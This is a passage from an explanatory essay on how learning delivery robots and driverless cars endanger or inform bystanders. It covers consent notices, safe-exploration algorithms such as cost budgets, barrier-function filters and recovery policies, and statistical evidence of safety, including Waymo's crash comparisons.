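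The stripes moved right on the first day, when 1,369 people walked through, and left on the second, when 1,555 did. Walkers' average sideways position differed by about 6 cm between the two days, in the direction the stripes moved. Nobody asked to be excluded after passing through. Mikawa, Fukiage and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Visual Motion Patterns for Pedestrian Guidance with Multi-Display Signage*, repeated the procedure at the same museum over 25 days and 18,402 passages, and again received no requests.

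### What zero objections can show

Museum visitors clearly don't often ask for their data back. The first museum trial had no requests in 2,924 passages, so the true rate was probably below about one in a thousand. For the longer trial, the limit is about one in 6,000. These limits assume that each of *n* people independently has a probability *p* of asking for exclusion. The chance that nobody asks is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. Repeat visits and groups make both limits less certain.

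A visitor who doesn't object may still mind, because she may not have seen the notice. Mikawa and colleagues observe that people can overlook or misunderstand signs, and give this as a reason for guiding pedestrians with stripes. In *A Checklist for Deploying Robots in Public* (Liang, Babel and colleagues, 2026), experienced researchers advise others to keep checking whether their data-protection signs are visible, and to move them if not. A sign on a moving robot is harder to read. If a pedestrian and a delivery robot approach each other at a combined 3 m/s, someone who can make out the lettering from five metres has less than two seconds to read it.

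A bystander also has to understand the notice. Without signs, people at Astor Place wondered whether the barrels were a joke or an art project. A short notice would have cleared that up, but a notice for a learning robot has to explain the stranger idea that the robot may pass people at different distances to find out what happens. Even a clear explanation may not be enough if the robot's appearance suggests otherwise. Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Isn't Power*, point out that a robot can close its eyes while cameras elsewhere on its body stay on. They argue that people may react to such lifelike cues even when they know the cues are misleading.

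To opt out, a bystander needs another way to go. The museum provided one, but people waiting at an airport café had none when a cleaning robot headed for a gap in their queue. They could have avoided it only by giving up their places. When the New York team temporarily moved its robot barrels to a traffic island with a subway entrance in the middle, people complained that the robots were a danger. Someone who needs the subway can't easily avoid a robot beside the entrance.

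Finally, a bystander must be able to refuse without pressure or penalty. At the museum, a staff member near the entrance invited visitors to walk through, and staff encouraged those who stopped midway to keep going. The staff were friendly, but a visitor with doubts had to resist their invitation, perhaps while her family walked ahead. Deleting her data was simple, because the museum tracked people with a laser scanner and staff could discard all the data from a stretch of time. The identification problem makes deletion much harder with a robot fleet's video. If the robot has already used a clip to update its policy, deleting the clip does not undo the update.

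An invented example shows how many objections these steps can hide. Suppose 3,000 people arrive and 150 would rather not take part. Fifty of them read the notice, and 40 understand it. Thirty then take the other route, while ten walk through anyway to stay with their friends. If each of those ten has a one-in-twenty chance of asking for deletion, there is a 60% chance that nobody asks. If nobody does, the researchers would report zero objections while holding data on 120 people who did not want to take part.

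It would be more informative to count the people who take the other route, and to compare days with and without the notice. The museum's published totals cover only those who walked between the screens. The questionnaire in the longer trial covered the stripes, tiredness and sickness, but not whether visitors had read the notice.

### People whom a notice does not reach

A printed notice is no use to a blind pedestrian who doesn't know it is there. For *I was Confused by It; It was Confused by Me*, Bhat and Zhao (2022) interviewed 17 legally blind people in 2021, of whom 13 had little or no vision and four had low vision. All had used or encountered a vacuum robot, a delivery robot or a drone, though only six had any experience of delivery robots. The interviews can't be used to estimate how common a problem is, but they provide a very good account of what it is like to experience one.

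Thomas, who is 79, heard something between bursts of traffic noise on a San Francisco sidewalk, and then his cane touched a moving box. He guessed it was a delivery robot only after feeling it with his hand. Ara, who has low vision, walked into one when the sun was in her face. Others worried that their guide dogs, which aren't trained for robots, might not move out of the way. A sign at the end of the block would not have helped any of them, and people can use a separate route only if they can find it.

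Participants wanted to know what a robot's sensors were capturing and why. Thomas asked about drones, "Why is this thing here? What's it looking at? Am I involved?" The last question is especially hard for the maker of a learning robot to answer, because the company may never use a clip that shows him, or may later train a policy on it. Sighted people can at least notice a lens and turn away, but John, who has low vision, said it was distressing for a blind person to be watched by someone they could not watch in return.

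Children can see the notice but may not be able to read it or judge what it means. In the first part of the longer museum trial, about 5% of questionnaire respondents, or roughly 57 children, were under ten. The rule that walking past the notice meant agreement applied to them too. At a museum, a parent has probably made the decision, but a child walking home from school has nobody to decide for them. Children may also be keen to approach a robot. Berzuk and colleagues cite research in which children treated robots as friends and told them secrets they would not have told an adult.

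### Ways to inform people and ways to refuse

None of these studies directly compared signs, lights, sounds, apps and gestures, so any ranking rests on interviews and observation. Signs can carry the most detail, including a phone number for complaints. Liang and colleagues recommend giving the public a way to contact the researchers and have data removed. Signs work best where people have time to read them, so detailed signs are probably better placed at the ends of a street than on the side of a robot.

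People notice lights faster but learn less from them. Two of Bhat and Zhao's low-vision participants used indicator lights to keep track of their vacuum robots when other noise drowned out the sound of the robots. Others found the lights too small or dim, and a color-blind participant had trouble telling the colors apart. A light that turns red to show that a robot is recording would therefore need to be large and to change in some way besides color, such as by flashing.

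All 17 participants suggested that robots should make a distinctive sound. This could warn blind pedestrians that a robot is nearby, but they couldn't tell from a beep whether it was filming or experimenting. A spoken message could include that information, but a dozen talking robots on a street at lunchtime might drown out the sounds that blind people use to find their way. One participant wanted a phone app that would announce nearby drones and their purpose. An app could give more detail in speech and also transmit a request to keep away, but people would have to install it, carry a phone and perhaps reveal their location to a company they are trying to avoid.

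Gestures need no equipment, but people have to agree on what they mean. At Astor Place, people waved to call the barrels over, so a robot that treated every wave as a refusal would have misunderstood them. One interviewee was impressed by how well a barrel responded to hand signals, but a hidden person was controlling it, and even the operators sometimes missed a request. A raised palm might be clearer than a wave, but it wouldn't help someone who doesn't know that a robot is coming.

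A bystander's movements can also amount to a refusal. The airport researchers assumed this when they turned their cameras away from people who looked uncomfortable. The cleaning robots were much worse at interpreting people's movements. One stopped in front of a woman and her child, then drove into their path as they walked around it, and they had to hurry to get past. A robot that can't tell when someone is avoiding it should not treat the lack of a clear gesture as permission.

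The delivery company could avoid much of this difficulty by reversing the default. Its robots would try the 60 cm pass only on adults who had signed up, whom they could recognize by a signal from their phones, and would keep at least 80 cm from everyone else. The blind woman and the toddler would then be left out of the experiment without having to do anything. The company would get less data, mostly from people who like robots, and it would still need to make sure that a robot passing close to a volunteer did not move toward somebody else.

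## How exploration endangers people, and how algorithms limit it

If a company promises to keep its robots 80 cm away from everyone who has not signed up, its engineers have to make the robots keep that distance even while the robots are learning. Algorithms can greatly reduce the danger that exploration adds, but so far they can rule it out only under assumptions that often fail on a busy sidewalk.

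### Where the danger comes from

The most obvious danger comes from untried actions. Suppose the delivery robot aims to pass people at 80 cm, but its exploratory noise makes the actual gap vary in a bell curve around that distance, with a standard deviation of 10 cm. It will pass about one person in 44 at less than 60 cm, and about one in 740 at less than 50 cm. If the company's robots pass 2,000 people a day on a street, they will pass about 45 of them at less than 60 cm, including two or three at less than 50 cm.

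*SafeMimic* (Bahety, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) measured how often such trials go wrong on a real robot doing household tasks. The robot watched one video of a person doing a chore, such as putting food in an oven, and then tried variations on the person's movements until something worked. When the robot had no safety check, a human monitor judged 14.2% of its actions unsafe, compared with 13.4% when it only replayed the person's movements. Most of the danger apparently came from using movements that nobody had adapted to that robot, and the random variation added little.

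A robot can also misjudge where people are or where they are going. In *DODGER*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) sent a humanoid robot with a laser scanner through a group of five walking people. The software mistook two of them for a single obstacle until some time after they had moved apart. It also briefly registered an almost stationary person as approaching. Another person walked at about 0.9 m/s, which is a slow stroll but faster than any pedestrian in the robot's training. The robot reached its goal without hitting anyone, but the software made both errors in a single short walk.

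Finally, a policy can get worse after engineers have tested it. In some of Nagahisa and colleagues' simulated runs, the performance of two competing methods collapsed in the middle of training, while their own method kept improving. Testing one of the failed policies shortly before its collapse would have given engineers no warning. How much testing a changing policy needs is a difficult statistical question.

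Which of these dangers bystanders face depends on how the robot learns. If the company is only recording, a remote driver chooses the actions, so the main risk is that the driver overlooks someone. Retraining a fleet on its logs adds the risk of a bad update. Learning by trial and error on the spot adds untried actions, and updates may come too quickly for anyone to test them.

Engineers would conventionally deal with this by proving that the controller behaves safely. Jafari, Nguyen and Liu (2026), in *Stability and Comfort in Mobile Robot-Pedestrian Interactions*, point out that standard learning methods don't provide such a proof, because a neural network lacks the explicit mathematical structure that the usual tools require. Experiments can show that the controller works in the situations the engineers thought of, but some risk remains in all the others. A guarantee requires adding something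 to the learning algorithm.

### A budget for harm

One addition is a limit on how much harm the robot may do. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, set out the standard version, which in slightly simplified notation is:

Choose π to maximise *R*(π) = E[Σ *r*(*x*ₜ, *a*ₜ)], while keeping *C*(π) = E[Σ *c*(*x*ₜ, *a*ₜ)] ≤ *d*.

- π is the policy.
- *x*ₜ is the state at time step *t*, such as the positions and speeds of the robot and the people around it, and *a*ₜ is the action that the policy chooses there.
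- *r* is the reward for that step, and *c* is its cost. The cost could be 1 for a contact with a person and 0 otherwise.
- Σ adds up the steps of one trip, from *t* = 0 to *t* = *T* − 1, where *T* is the number of steps.
- E stands for the expected value, the average over all the ways the trip could go. It depends on how the robot and its surroundings really behave, which the algorithm does not know at the start.
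- *R*(π) and *C*(π) are therefore the average reward and the average cost of a trip under the policy.
- *d* is the cost budget, the most that a trip may cost on average.

If contacts only reduce the reward, the robot can make up for them by arriving more often or sooner. A budget for contacts prevents this, since no amount of extra reward justifies going over it. Engineers can also count a fall more heavily than a brush against a sleeve, or count side effects on property.

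The budget's weakness is that it limits only an average. A budget of 0.01 contacts a trip permits 100 contacts over 10,000 trips, and the formula doesn't determine who is touched. If 500 of those trips go past a nursing home, a policy that touches somebody on one in five of them, and nobody anywhere else, stays exactly within budget. Something like this could happen without anyone intending it, because an algorithm that maximises reward will use up its budget where contacts save the most time, which may well be behind people who walk slowly.

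The company could set separate budgets for the nursing home's street or for people with walkers. The robot would then have to recognise these people reliably, and the engineers would need enough data to estimate each average.

In principle, a budget of zero solves the problem, because non-negative costs can average zero only if every cost is zero. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Humanoid Robot Safe and Comfortable Locomotion Policy*, gave a humanoid robot a zero budget for coming within 0.8 m of an obstacle. In test runs on a six-metre course, the robot was still within 0.6 m of an obstacle for 0.8 seconds. With a policy trained using ordinary penalties, it was that close for 1.7 seconds, so the zero budget reduced the time spent too close to obstacles but did not eliminate it.

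### When the budget holds

Even the average may exceed the budget for most of the training. A common type of algorithm maximises *R*(π) − λ × (*C*(π) − *d*), where λ is the penalty for each unit of cost. The algorithm raises the penalty while the robot is over budget and lowers it while the robot is under. It therefore corrects a penalty that is too low only after the robot has caused too much harm. Vignola and colleagues note that many such methods are safe only once training has converged, meaning the policy has stopped changing much.

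Some constrained algorithms still exceed their safety limit at the end of training. In *SafeExplorer*, Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) gave a standard constrained algorithm a limit of 0.05 falls per episode for a simulated four-legged robot. It ended training at 0.96 falls per episode, about 19 times the limit.

The method of Vignola and colleagues is designed to stay within the budget in every episode, including the first. It needs a rough model of how the robot moves and a starting policy that is safe under every plausible version of that model. The algorithm samples a set of models and looks for the most rewarding policy whose expected cost stays a little below *d* in all of them. The policy must also gather enough new information to keep the robot from only repeating familiar behavior. The resulting data rule out some of the models, which lets the robot try more.

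Under the paper's assumptions, there is a high probability that the expected cost stays within its limit throughout learning. In a test on a remote-controlled race car that had to steer round tyres, the method improved on the starting policy while staying within its safety limit. A version that relied on a single average estimate had higher collision costs.

Pedestrians, however, are harder to predict than tyres. The proof assumes that whatever the model leaves out behaves like random noise that follows a bell curve and is independent from one step to the next. Errors in predicting a toddler who has just seen a dog do not fit that assumption. The car also used neural networks, which the proof does not cover. Even if all the assumptions held, the limit would apply to an average across episodes, so a pedestrian could get hurt without the company exceeding it.

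### How much room the robot needs to stop

When a person is about to walk into the robot, a rule for that moment protects them better. Suppose the delivery robot takes 0.2 seconds to react and brakes at 2 m/s², while a woman looking at her phone walks straight toward it at 1.4 m/s.

During the delay, the robot travels 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.3 m. It then needs 1.5 / 2 = 0.75 seconds to stop, which takes another 1.5² / (2 × 2) = 0.56 m. In those 0.95 seconds, the woman walks 1.33 m. There must therefore be about 2.2 m between them when she comes into view if the robot is to be standing still by the time she reaches it. Slowing down helps a lot:

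| Robot's speed | Robot travels | Woman walks | Clearance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m/s | 0.86 m | 1.33 m | 2.2 m |
| 1.0 m/s | 0.45 m | 0.98 m | 1.4 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.16 m | 0.63 m | 0.8 m |
| 0.3 m/s | 0.08 m | 0.49 m | 0.6 m |

If the robot kept 2.2 m of clearance on every side in case somebody turned toward it, it could not pass anyone at full speed on the many sidewalks narrower than that. At 0.5 m/s, it would need only the 80 cm the company has promised, but a 600 m delivery would take 20 minutes instead of less than seven.

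The company could reasonably object that people rarely turn and walk into a robot beside them. A robot that relies on this can pass much closer at full speed, but its safety then depends on predicting how each person will move.

### Filters that overrule the policy

A safety filter is a separate check that replaces a proposed action when it could lead to an unsafe state. Many filters use a control barrier function, a formula *h* that is positive inside the safe region, zero on its boundary and negative outside. For the delivery robot, *h* could be the gap to the nearest person minus 0.8 m. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, state the condition that each action has to meet, which in words is:

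rate of change of *h* ≥ −α × *h*

α is a positive number that engineers choose. If it is 1 per second, a robot 2.3 m from someone standing still may approach at its full 1.5 m/s, because *h* is 1.5. At 1.3 m, it may approach at no more than 0.5 m/s, and at 0.8 m it may not approach at all. When an action fails the test, the filter substitutes the closest action that passes. In the simplest case, it adds just enough velocity directly away from the obstacle and leaves the sideways movement unchanged.

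If the robot starts in the safe region and every action meets the condition, *h* never falls below zero. This guarantee is much better for bystanders than a cost budget, because it applies at every moment and gives a nursing-home resident the same protection as anyone else.

Keeping the promise can be difficult, though. If the woman with the phone is 1.3 m away and still walking toward the robot at 1.4 m/s, and the gap is allowed to shrink by only 0.5 m/s, the robot has to back away at 0.9 m/s or swerve. With a wall on one side and a cyclist behind, it may have no permissible action left. During simulated training in a dense crowd, Park and colleagues found that an action meeting all the constraints existed in 99.6% of their calculations. They loosened the constraints for the rest. At 50 calculations a second, the remaining 0.4% amounts to one failure every five seconds on average, although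 the failures probably came in clusters.

The proof also assumes continuous control. Yang and colleagues show that it holds approximately for small time steps, typically 0.01 seconds or less. A robot that decides three times a second, like the one in *SELFI*, can get nearly a metre closer to an oncoming pedestrian between decisions. The filter in *Can I join you?* (2026), which keeps humanoid robots apart as they move in a group, assumes that a remotely driven robot stays where it was last observed until the next update. The paper therefore calls the filter a safety intervention and does not claim that it guarantees no collisions. In *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Walter, Markgraf and colleagues add that good barrier functions are hard to find for complex systems and that uncertainty remains difficult to handle.

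### People the filter does not know about

A filter can protect only the people included in its calculations. The filter in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) ran on a physical robot and calculated a barrier value for each pedestrian the robot tracked, so a person the robot failed to track would not have affected its speed.

If a parked van hides the woman with the phone until she is 1.5 m from the delivery robot, the robot will still be moving at almost 0.8 m/s when they meet, with about 12 joules of kinetic energy instead of the 45 it has at full speed. Some drone rules limit impact energy directly. If the robot never detects her, the 80 cm minimum in its software has no effect. The robot does not brake, and the two meet at a combined 2.9 m/s.

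*Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters* (2026) describes a filter that works from camera images without estimating where each obstacle is. This avoids some tracking errors, but a single filter that works in unfamiliar places is still a goal for future work.

A less demanding precaution is for the robot to slow down wherever its view is blocked. The company would have to accept slower deliveries on streets with many parked vans, and the robot would have to detect which parts of the street are hidden from its sensors.

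### What a policy learns behind a filter

Filters make exploration safer, but they can also hide flaws in what a robot has learned. In a simulated navigation task, Yang and colleagues trained a policy with a filter that corrected every unsafe action. The policy reached its goal in 98.8% of tests with the filter on, but only 38.7% with it off. A policy trained without a filter succeeded in 51.4%. The filtered policy had apparently come to depend on the corrections. When Yang and colleagues also penalised the policy for needing correction, it succeeded in 92.7% of tests with the filter off.

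Walter and colleagues explain that adding the filter only after training can also cause failures, because the policy may have come to rely on unsafe actions that the filter now forbids. The company should probably keep the filter on during both training and deployment, and test the policy without it away from the public.

Park and colleagues found that training behind a filter also slowed learning. In simulation, they let a policy carry out its own actions and used the filter's corrections only to train it. This policy learned in 114 million steps, while the better of two policies that trained behind a filter needed 277 million. A policy evidently learns faster from its own collisions, but this way of training is acceptable only when the people are simulated.

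### Getting through the crowd

A robot can stay safe by not moving, but then it fails at its task. Park and colleagues came close to this result when they trained a policy with an alternative barrier function. The policy collided in only 1% of simulated runs, but it ran out of time in 76% and succeeded in 23%. A company could make this policy look excellent by reporting only its collision rate. The humanoid robot of Wang and colleagues had a milder version of the problem, succeeding in 86% of trials among moving figures but only 60% in a narrow passage.

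Bystanders have an interest in both sides of this trade-off. The woman with the phone wants the robot to stop in time, but a man in a wheelchair behind it wants it to move on. Engineers can loosen the barrier, slow the robot down or choose wider streets, and each choice shifts the burden to someone else.

A robot can avoid touching people and still make them uncomfortable. Jafari and colleagues distinguished physical safety from feeling safe and asked pedestrians to rate their encounters with a robot. People felt more comfortable when the robot took into account how soon it would reach them, although this made it slower. They preferred a human remote driver to either of the two automatic methods tested, probably because the human drove more smoothly. A filter that brakes hard at 80 cm may therefore startle people even if it prevents contact.

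### Recovery policies

A filter usually corrects one action at a time, while a recovery policy takes control until the robot is back in a safe state. If the delivery robot got caught between two groups of pedestrians, for example, its recovery policy might stop it, wait for a gap and steer it to the edge of the sidewalk before the learning policy resumed control.

Daneshmand and colleagues tested this idea on three simulated walking robots, where the danger was falling over. With a recovery policy and a learning method designed to work with it, the four-legged robot fell 830 times in training instead of 17,458, a 21-fold reduction. A simpler robot fell about 15 times instead of 3,899, a 255-fold reduction.

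The recovery policy must itself be learned, however, and the robot also falls during that training. When Daneshmand and colleagues counted those falls against a single training run, the reduction in falls for the four-legged robot shrank from 21-fold to 2.8-fold. A company could spread these falls over many training runs by reusing the recovery policy, and it could train the policy in simulation or on a closed site. The public would then benefit from the full reduction.

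Recovery can also fail. On a third simulated robot, recovery succeeded only 70 to 91% of the time in the states where it was needed. To handle this, the learning method imitated the recovery policy only when it had worked. On another robot, poor recovery policies led to about three times as many falls as having no recovery policy. Daneshmand and colleagues recommend testing how often a recovery policy works before training anything with it, and say that fewer falls in simulation do not guarantee safety in the real world. On a sidewalk, a robot making a move that usually works, such as reversing, can hit a child standing behind it.

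### Critics that predict accidents

Sometimes nobody can write a good formula for safety, particularly in a home, where the robot has to touch things to do its job. Engineers can instead train a safety critic, a network that estimates the chance that an action will lead to a failure. Bahety and colleagues trained a separate critic for each kind of failure, including collisions, excessive force and dropped objects. They trained the critics in simulation because the training data has to include accidents.

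Their robot then generated several possible movements and carried out the one with the lowest predicted risk. If every movement looked too dangerous, it reversed its last action and tried another way, sometimes with a different grip. This reduced the share of unsafe actions during exploration from 14.2% to 0.6%. This is the most encouraging of these results because the researchers measured it on a real robot.

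The critics sometimes raised false alarms, which stopped the robot from completing steps it could have done safely. They also covered only the failures that Bahety and colleagues had listed. The list did not include frightening a visitor or closing a drawer on a child's fingers, although the limit on force might catch the second. Reversing the last action closes a door that the robot has just opened, but it does not repair a dropped glass.

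### Practising with virtual pedestrians

The safest way for a robot to explore around people may be to simulate the people. Nagahisa and colleagues let a real robot drive around a real room while software simulated pedestrians. The robot's movements combined a fixed rule for avoiding people with a learned correction.

The robot first trained for 100,000 episodes in simulation with two pedestrians who noticed it and helped avoid a collision. The researchers then put it in a physical space with two pedestrians who ignored it, to see whether it could adapt. They tested it with virtual and real people, gave it 100 learning episodes with virtual pedestrians only, and repeated the tests.

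| Test | Collisions before | Collisions after | Time before | Time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual pedestrians, 50 runs | 44% | 18% | 6.6 s | 7.3 s |
| Real pedestrians, 30 runs | 60% | 40% | 8.8 s | 9.0 s |

The high collision rates before learning show how badly a policy can do when people behave differently from those in its simulator. The same method produced collision rates below 2% in the researchers' separate simulated tests, which used five pedestrians of the kind the policy had trained with. In the physical space, the robot initially tried to cross in front of people, which worked only if they made way. During the 100 learning episodes, it learned to wait, which took slightly longer.

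The improvement with virtual pedestrians is unlikely to be luck, but the improvement with real people could be. In the runs with real people, collisions fell from 18 in 30 to 12 in 30, and a difference at least that large would occur by chance about one time in five. A 40 percent collision rate is also far too high for a public sidewalk, so this robot would need much more training or a good filter before it could go near one.

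Training with virtual pedestrians has a great advantage for bystanders, because nobody had to walk in front of the robot while it was learning. But the simulation software has the exact position of every virtual pedestrian, whereas the robot has to find real people with a laser scanner. The detection software often misidentified stationary objects as people, so the researchers filtered out whatever did not move. This filter might also remove a person standing still, and practice with virtual pedestrians would not reveal the mistake.

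The virtual pedestrians were also designed to ignore the robot. A real pedestrian might speed up, step into the road or stop to take a picture, and might mind the robot passing 60 cm away even if they kept walking. The experiment did not test whether the robot could learn from such reactions, which are a large part of what it could learn only from real people.

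## How much evidence shows that a learning robot is safe

If the delivery company told the city council that its robots were safe because they had covered 50,000 miles without killing anyone, that record would be much weaker evidence than it sounds, and every update to the robots' policy would weaken it further.

### What a clean record can prove

Let *r* be the average number of deaths per mile. Assume that it stays the same from one mile to the next and that deaths happen independently of each other. The chance of driving *n* miles without a death is then e^(−*rn*). To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set that chance to 5%:

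e^(−*rn*) = 0.05, so *rn* = ln 20 ≈ 3, and *r* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 95% upper bound on the rate is 3/*n*, because at any higher rate a clean record over *n* miles would have less than a 5% chance of happening. The limits on how many museum visitors might ask for their data back came from the same rule.

For 50,000 miles, the bound is 3/50,000 deaths per mile, or 6,000 per 100 million miles. US roads had 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles in 2025 (TRIP, *Addressing Americas Traffic Safety Crisis*, 2026) and 1.02 in the first half of 2026 (Potter, *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History*). The company's record therefore can't rule out that its robots are 5,000 times as deadly per mile as ordinary traffic. Nobody believes a 40 kg robot is that dangerous, because it is light and slow, but the 50,000 miles add very little evidence of its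 safety.

Bringing the bound down to the 2025 road death rate would take about 273 million miles without a death. Serve's sidewalk fleet logs a million miles a month, so it would need almost 23 years. TRIP counts pedestrians and cyclists as 21% of road deaths, so bringing the bound down to the rate at which traffic kills them would take about 1.3 billion miles. A single death would raise the bound from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, and the company would then need over 50% more miles.

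Kalra (2017), in *Challenges and Approaches to Realizing Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, told the US Congress that it might not be possible to know how safe self-driving cars are until they are in widespread use. Bystanders might therefore be exposed to these cars before there is enough evidence to justify using them widely.

For a sidewalk robot, it makes more sense to count the people it passes than the miles it drives. At 2,000 passes a day, a ten-week trial involves 140,000 passes. Suppose exploration causes one extra fall per 100,000 passes, as in the earlier invented example. The chance that the trial ends without any such fall is e^(−1.4), or about 25%, so the company could finish the trial without learning about the problem.

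### Counting smaller harms

Less severe events provide evidence sooner because they are more common. Kalra gives US rates for 2015 of 1.12 deaths and 78 injuries per 100 million miles. A fleet would need to drive about 268 million miles without a death to show that it matches the death rate, but fewer than 4 million miles without an injury to show that it matches the injury rate. Near misses provide evidence even sooner. If the delivery robots normally come within 60 cm of about 45 people a day, engineers would probably notice within a day or two that an update had doubled that number.

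Near misses are a good guide to injury risk only if they rise and fall with injuries, and they may not. A filter that keeps the robot 80 cm away from everyone the robot detects could eliminate nearly all recorded close passes without protecting the people it fails to detect, whose near misses would not be logged.

The ratio of minor to serious harm can also differ between drivers. Figures published by the robotaxi company Waymo imply that human drivers covering the same distance in the same places as its cars would have had about 1,020 crashes with injuries, of which 58, or about 6%, would have been serious or fatal. Waymo's cars had about 180, of which three, or less than 2%, were serious or fatal. Judging the cars by minor injuries alone would therefore understate how much better they do on serious ones. With another machine, minor injuries could overstate the improvement, and a company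 that counted only minor collisions would not find out until somebody was badly hurt.

### Each update starts a new record

The rule of three assumes that *r* stays the same, but learning is meant to change it. If the robots drive *n*₁ miles under a policy with rate *r*₁, then *n*₂ miles under one with rate *r*₂, the chance of a clean record is e^−(*r*₁*n*₁ + *r*₂*n*₂). A clean record therefore bounds only the average rate, weighted by the miles driven under each policy.

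Suppose the fleet has driven a million miles without injuring anyone, the last 10,000 of them under the newest policy. The upper bound on its average injury rate is then 3 per million miles. But pedestrians will now encounter the newest policy, and the upper bound for that policy alone is 300 per million miles.

A robot that learns quickly replaces each policy before it has driven far enough to show that the policy is safe. If a delivery robot received new network weights once a minute, as the *SELFI* robot did, it would travel at most 90 m under each policy. Having no accidents over that distance would show only that the policy causes fewer than about 54 accidents a mile.

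In most of its safety comparisons, Waymo combines the miles from all its software releases, because splitting them up would leave too few crashes in each group. It points out that recent miles make up most of the total and that researchers who study automatic braking also combine different manufacturers' systems. This is a reasonable way to find out whether the fleet as a whole has reduced injuries, but it does not show whether the next release is safe. Waymo recognises this and tests each release before putting it on the road.

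### What a company can do about updates

The strictest policy would be to restart the count after every update. This is unworkable for deaths, since the robots would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles without learning anything. It is more practical for injuries, but it still gives the company a reason to delay updates, including those that fix a known danger.

The company could instead limit the size of each update, so that the old miles still provide some evidence of safety. But small differences add up over a trip. On a 600 m delivery at full speed, a robot that decides three times a second makes 1,200 decisions. If the new policy has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing differently at each one, up to 11% of deliveries could still include a choice the old policy wouldn't have made. Most of those choices would be harmless, but the old record can't establish that. To guarantee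 no more than one extra accident per million deliveries on this basis alone, the chance per decision would have to be below about 1 in 1.2 billion, and the robot would hardly learn at all.

Developers can also run each new policy on recordings of situations that earlier ones handled badly. This is a good way to catch a policy that has lost a skill. But the people in a recording can't react to what the new policy does. If the old policy stopped for a woman with a pram and the new one swerves left, the recording doesn't show whether she would have stepped left too. Kalra describes a similar method, shadow mode, in which software makes driving decisions without carrying them out while a person drives. It adds no risk for the public, but it also can't show how people would have responded, and Kalra considered it unproven in 2017.

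Simulated people can respond to a robot, and a computer can test far more encounters than a fleet could have. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and put its software in the place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But humans had caused all of these crashes, so the test could not reveal mistakes that only software would make. Simulated pedestrians can also be too cooperative, which is why Nagahisa and colleagues' robot at first often collided with people who did not make way.

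*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) describes the usual compromise for new types of self-driving vehicle: start with a few and add more if nothing surprising happens. A sidewalk company could do the same with each update. A bad policy would then reach fewer people, but with so few robots, a rare danger would also take a long time to appear. The company should probably test each update in replay and simulation before release, then try it on a few robots, and count injuries separately for every major version.

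### Driverless cars compared with human drivers

Waymo's cars provide by far the most evidence about robots among the public. The latest peer-reviewed comparison that the company cites, by Kusano and colleagues in 2025, covered 56.7 million miles. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, notes that it found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Waymo has since applied the same methods to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026:

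| Crashes that injured | Expected from human drivers | Waymo's cars | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 93 | 7 | 93% fewer |
| Cyclists | 65 | 9 | 86% fewer |
| Anyone | about 1,020 | about 180 | 82% fewer |

The Waymo column comes from crash reports that the company must file with NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, and covers only trips with nobody in the driver's seat. A crash counts if it injured anyone, inside or outside the car, regardless of fault. The human figures come from police reports on passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo's researchers adjust these figures to give more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and raise the injury figures because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police.

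Sceptics can question both adjustments. But even without the one for unreported crashes, the estimate for human drivers would be about 63 crashes that injured pedestrians and about 44 that injured cyclists. Waymo's totals would still be 89% lower for pedestrians and 80% lower for cyclists.

The choice of comparison area matters more. In *Rise of the machines*, a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) put the human rate in the San Francisco urban area at 1.27 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's adjusted human benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71. Waymo has a good reason to favour dense neighbourhoods, since its cars spend their time there, but the fivefold difference shows how much the comparison depends on the benchmark. Waymo's own crash rate there, 0.67, is lower than both human rates.

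Teoh and colleagues used a different method to make the crashes comparable. They read the reports on 736 crashes from several companies and judged for each one whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Of these, 22% met that standard. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. The researchers acknowledge that judging crashes this way is subjective, but their method doesn't require an estimate of how many crashes people fail to report.

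The result is inconclusive for bystanders. The 64 crashes included one with a pedestrian and three with cyclists. Waymo's crash rate was 0.24 times the human rate for pedestrians (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 1.69) and 1.19 times the human rate for cyclists (0.38 to 3.69). Waymo's longer record, however, is strong evidence that its cars injure fewer pedestrians and cyclists than human drivers do. That evidence would be more convincing if independent researchers repeated their analysis on the newer miles.

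Empty cars also make injury rates harder to compare, because they have no one inside to injure. Jang found that injuries occurred in 28% of driverless crashes and 66% of human-driven ones, and that empty cars accounted for about 42% of that gap. Pedestrians should benefit little from that part of the gap, since an empty car endangers them as much as an occupied one.

Another objection is that the average human driver is a low standard, because the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. Waymo cites an insurance study in which its cars had 90% fewer injury claims than recent human-driven models, but some people driving those models are distracted too. And even 271.3 million miles are too few for the company to test whether its cars cause fewer deaths.

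These findings cannot simply be extended to other robots. Teoh and colleagues could calculate a rate only for Waymo because other companies publish few or no mileage figures. Waymo also tests its software before each release, so its record is poor evidence about a robot that changes its policy while driving or experiments with passing closer to strangers.

### Injuries from sidewalk robots and humanoids

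On 26 October 2026, a Starship delivery robot in Tallinn drove onto a pedestrian crossing against a red light. According to The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*, a city bus braked sharply and hit the robot, and standing passengers fell. The bus operator said up to nine people were injured. Starship blamed night-time lighting, an illuminated advertisement and the alignment of the traffic signals, and kept its robots away from the junction while it investigated.

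By this account, the robot misread a signal and was not experimenting. Its low weight did not protect the passengers, because the bus threw them off their feet. A company that judged safety by how closely its robots passed pedestrians would have missed this danger.

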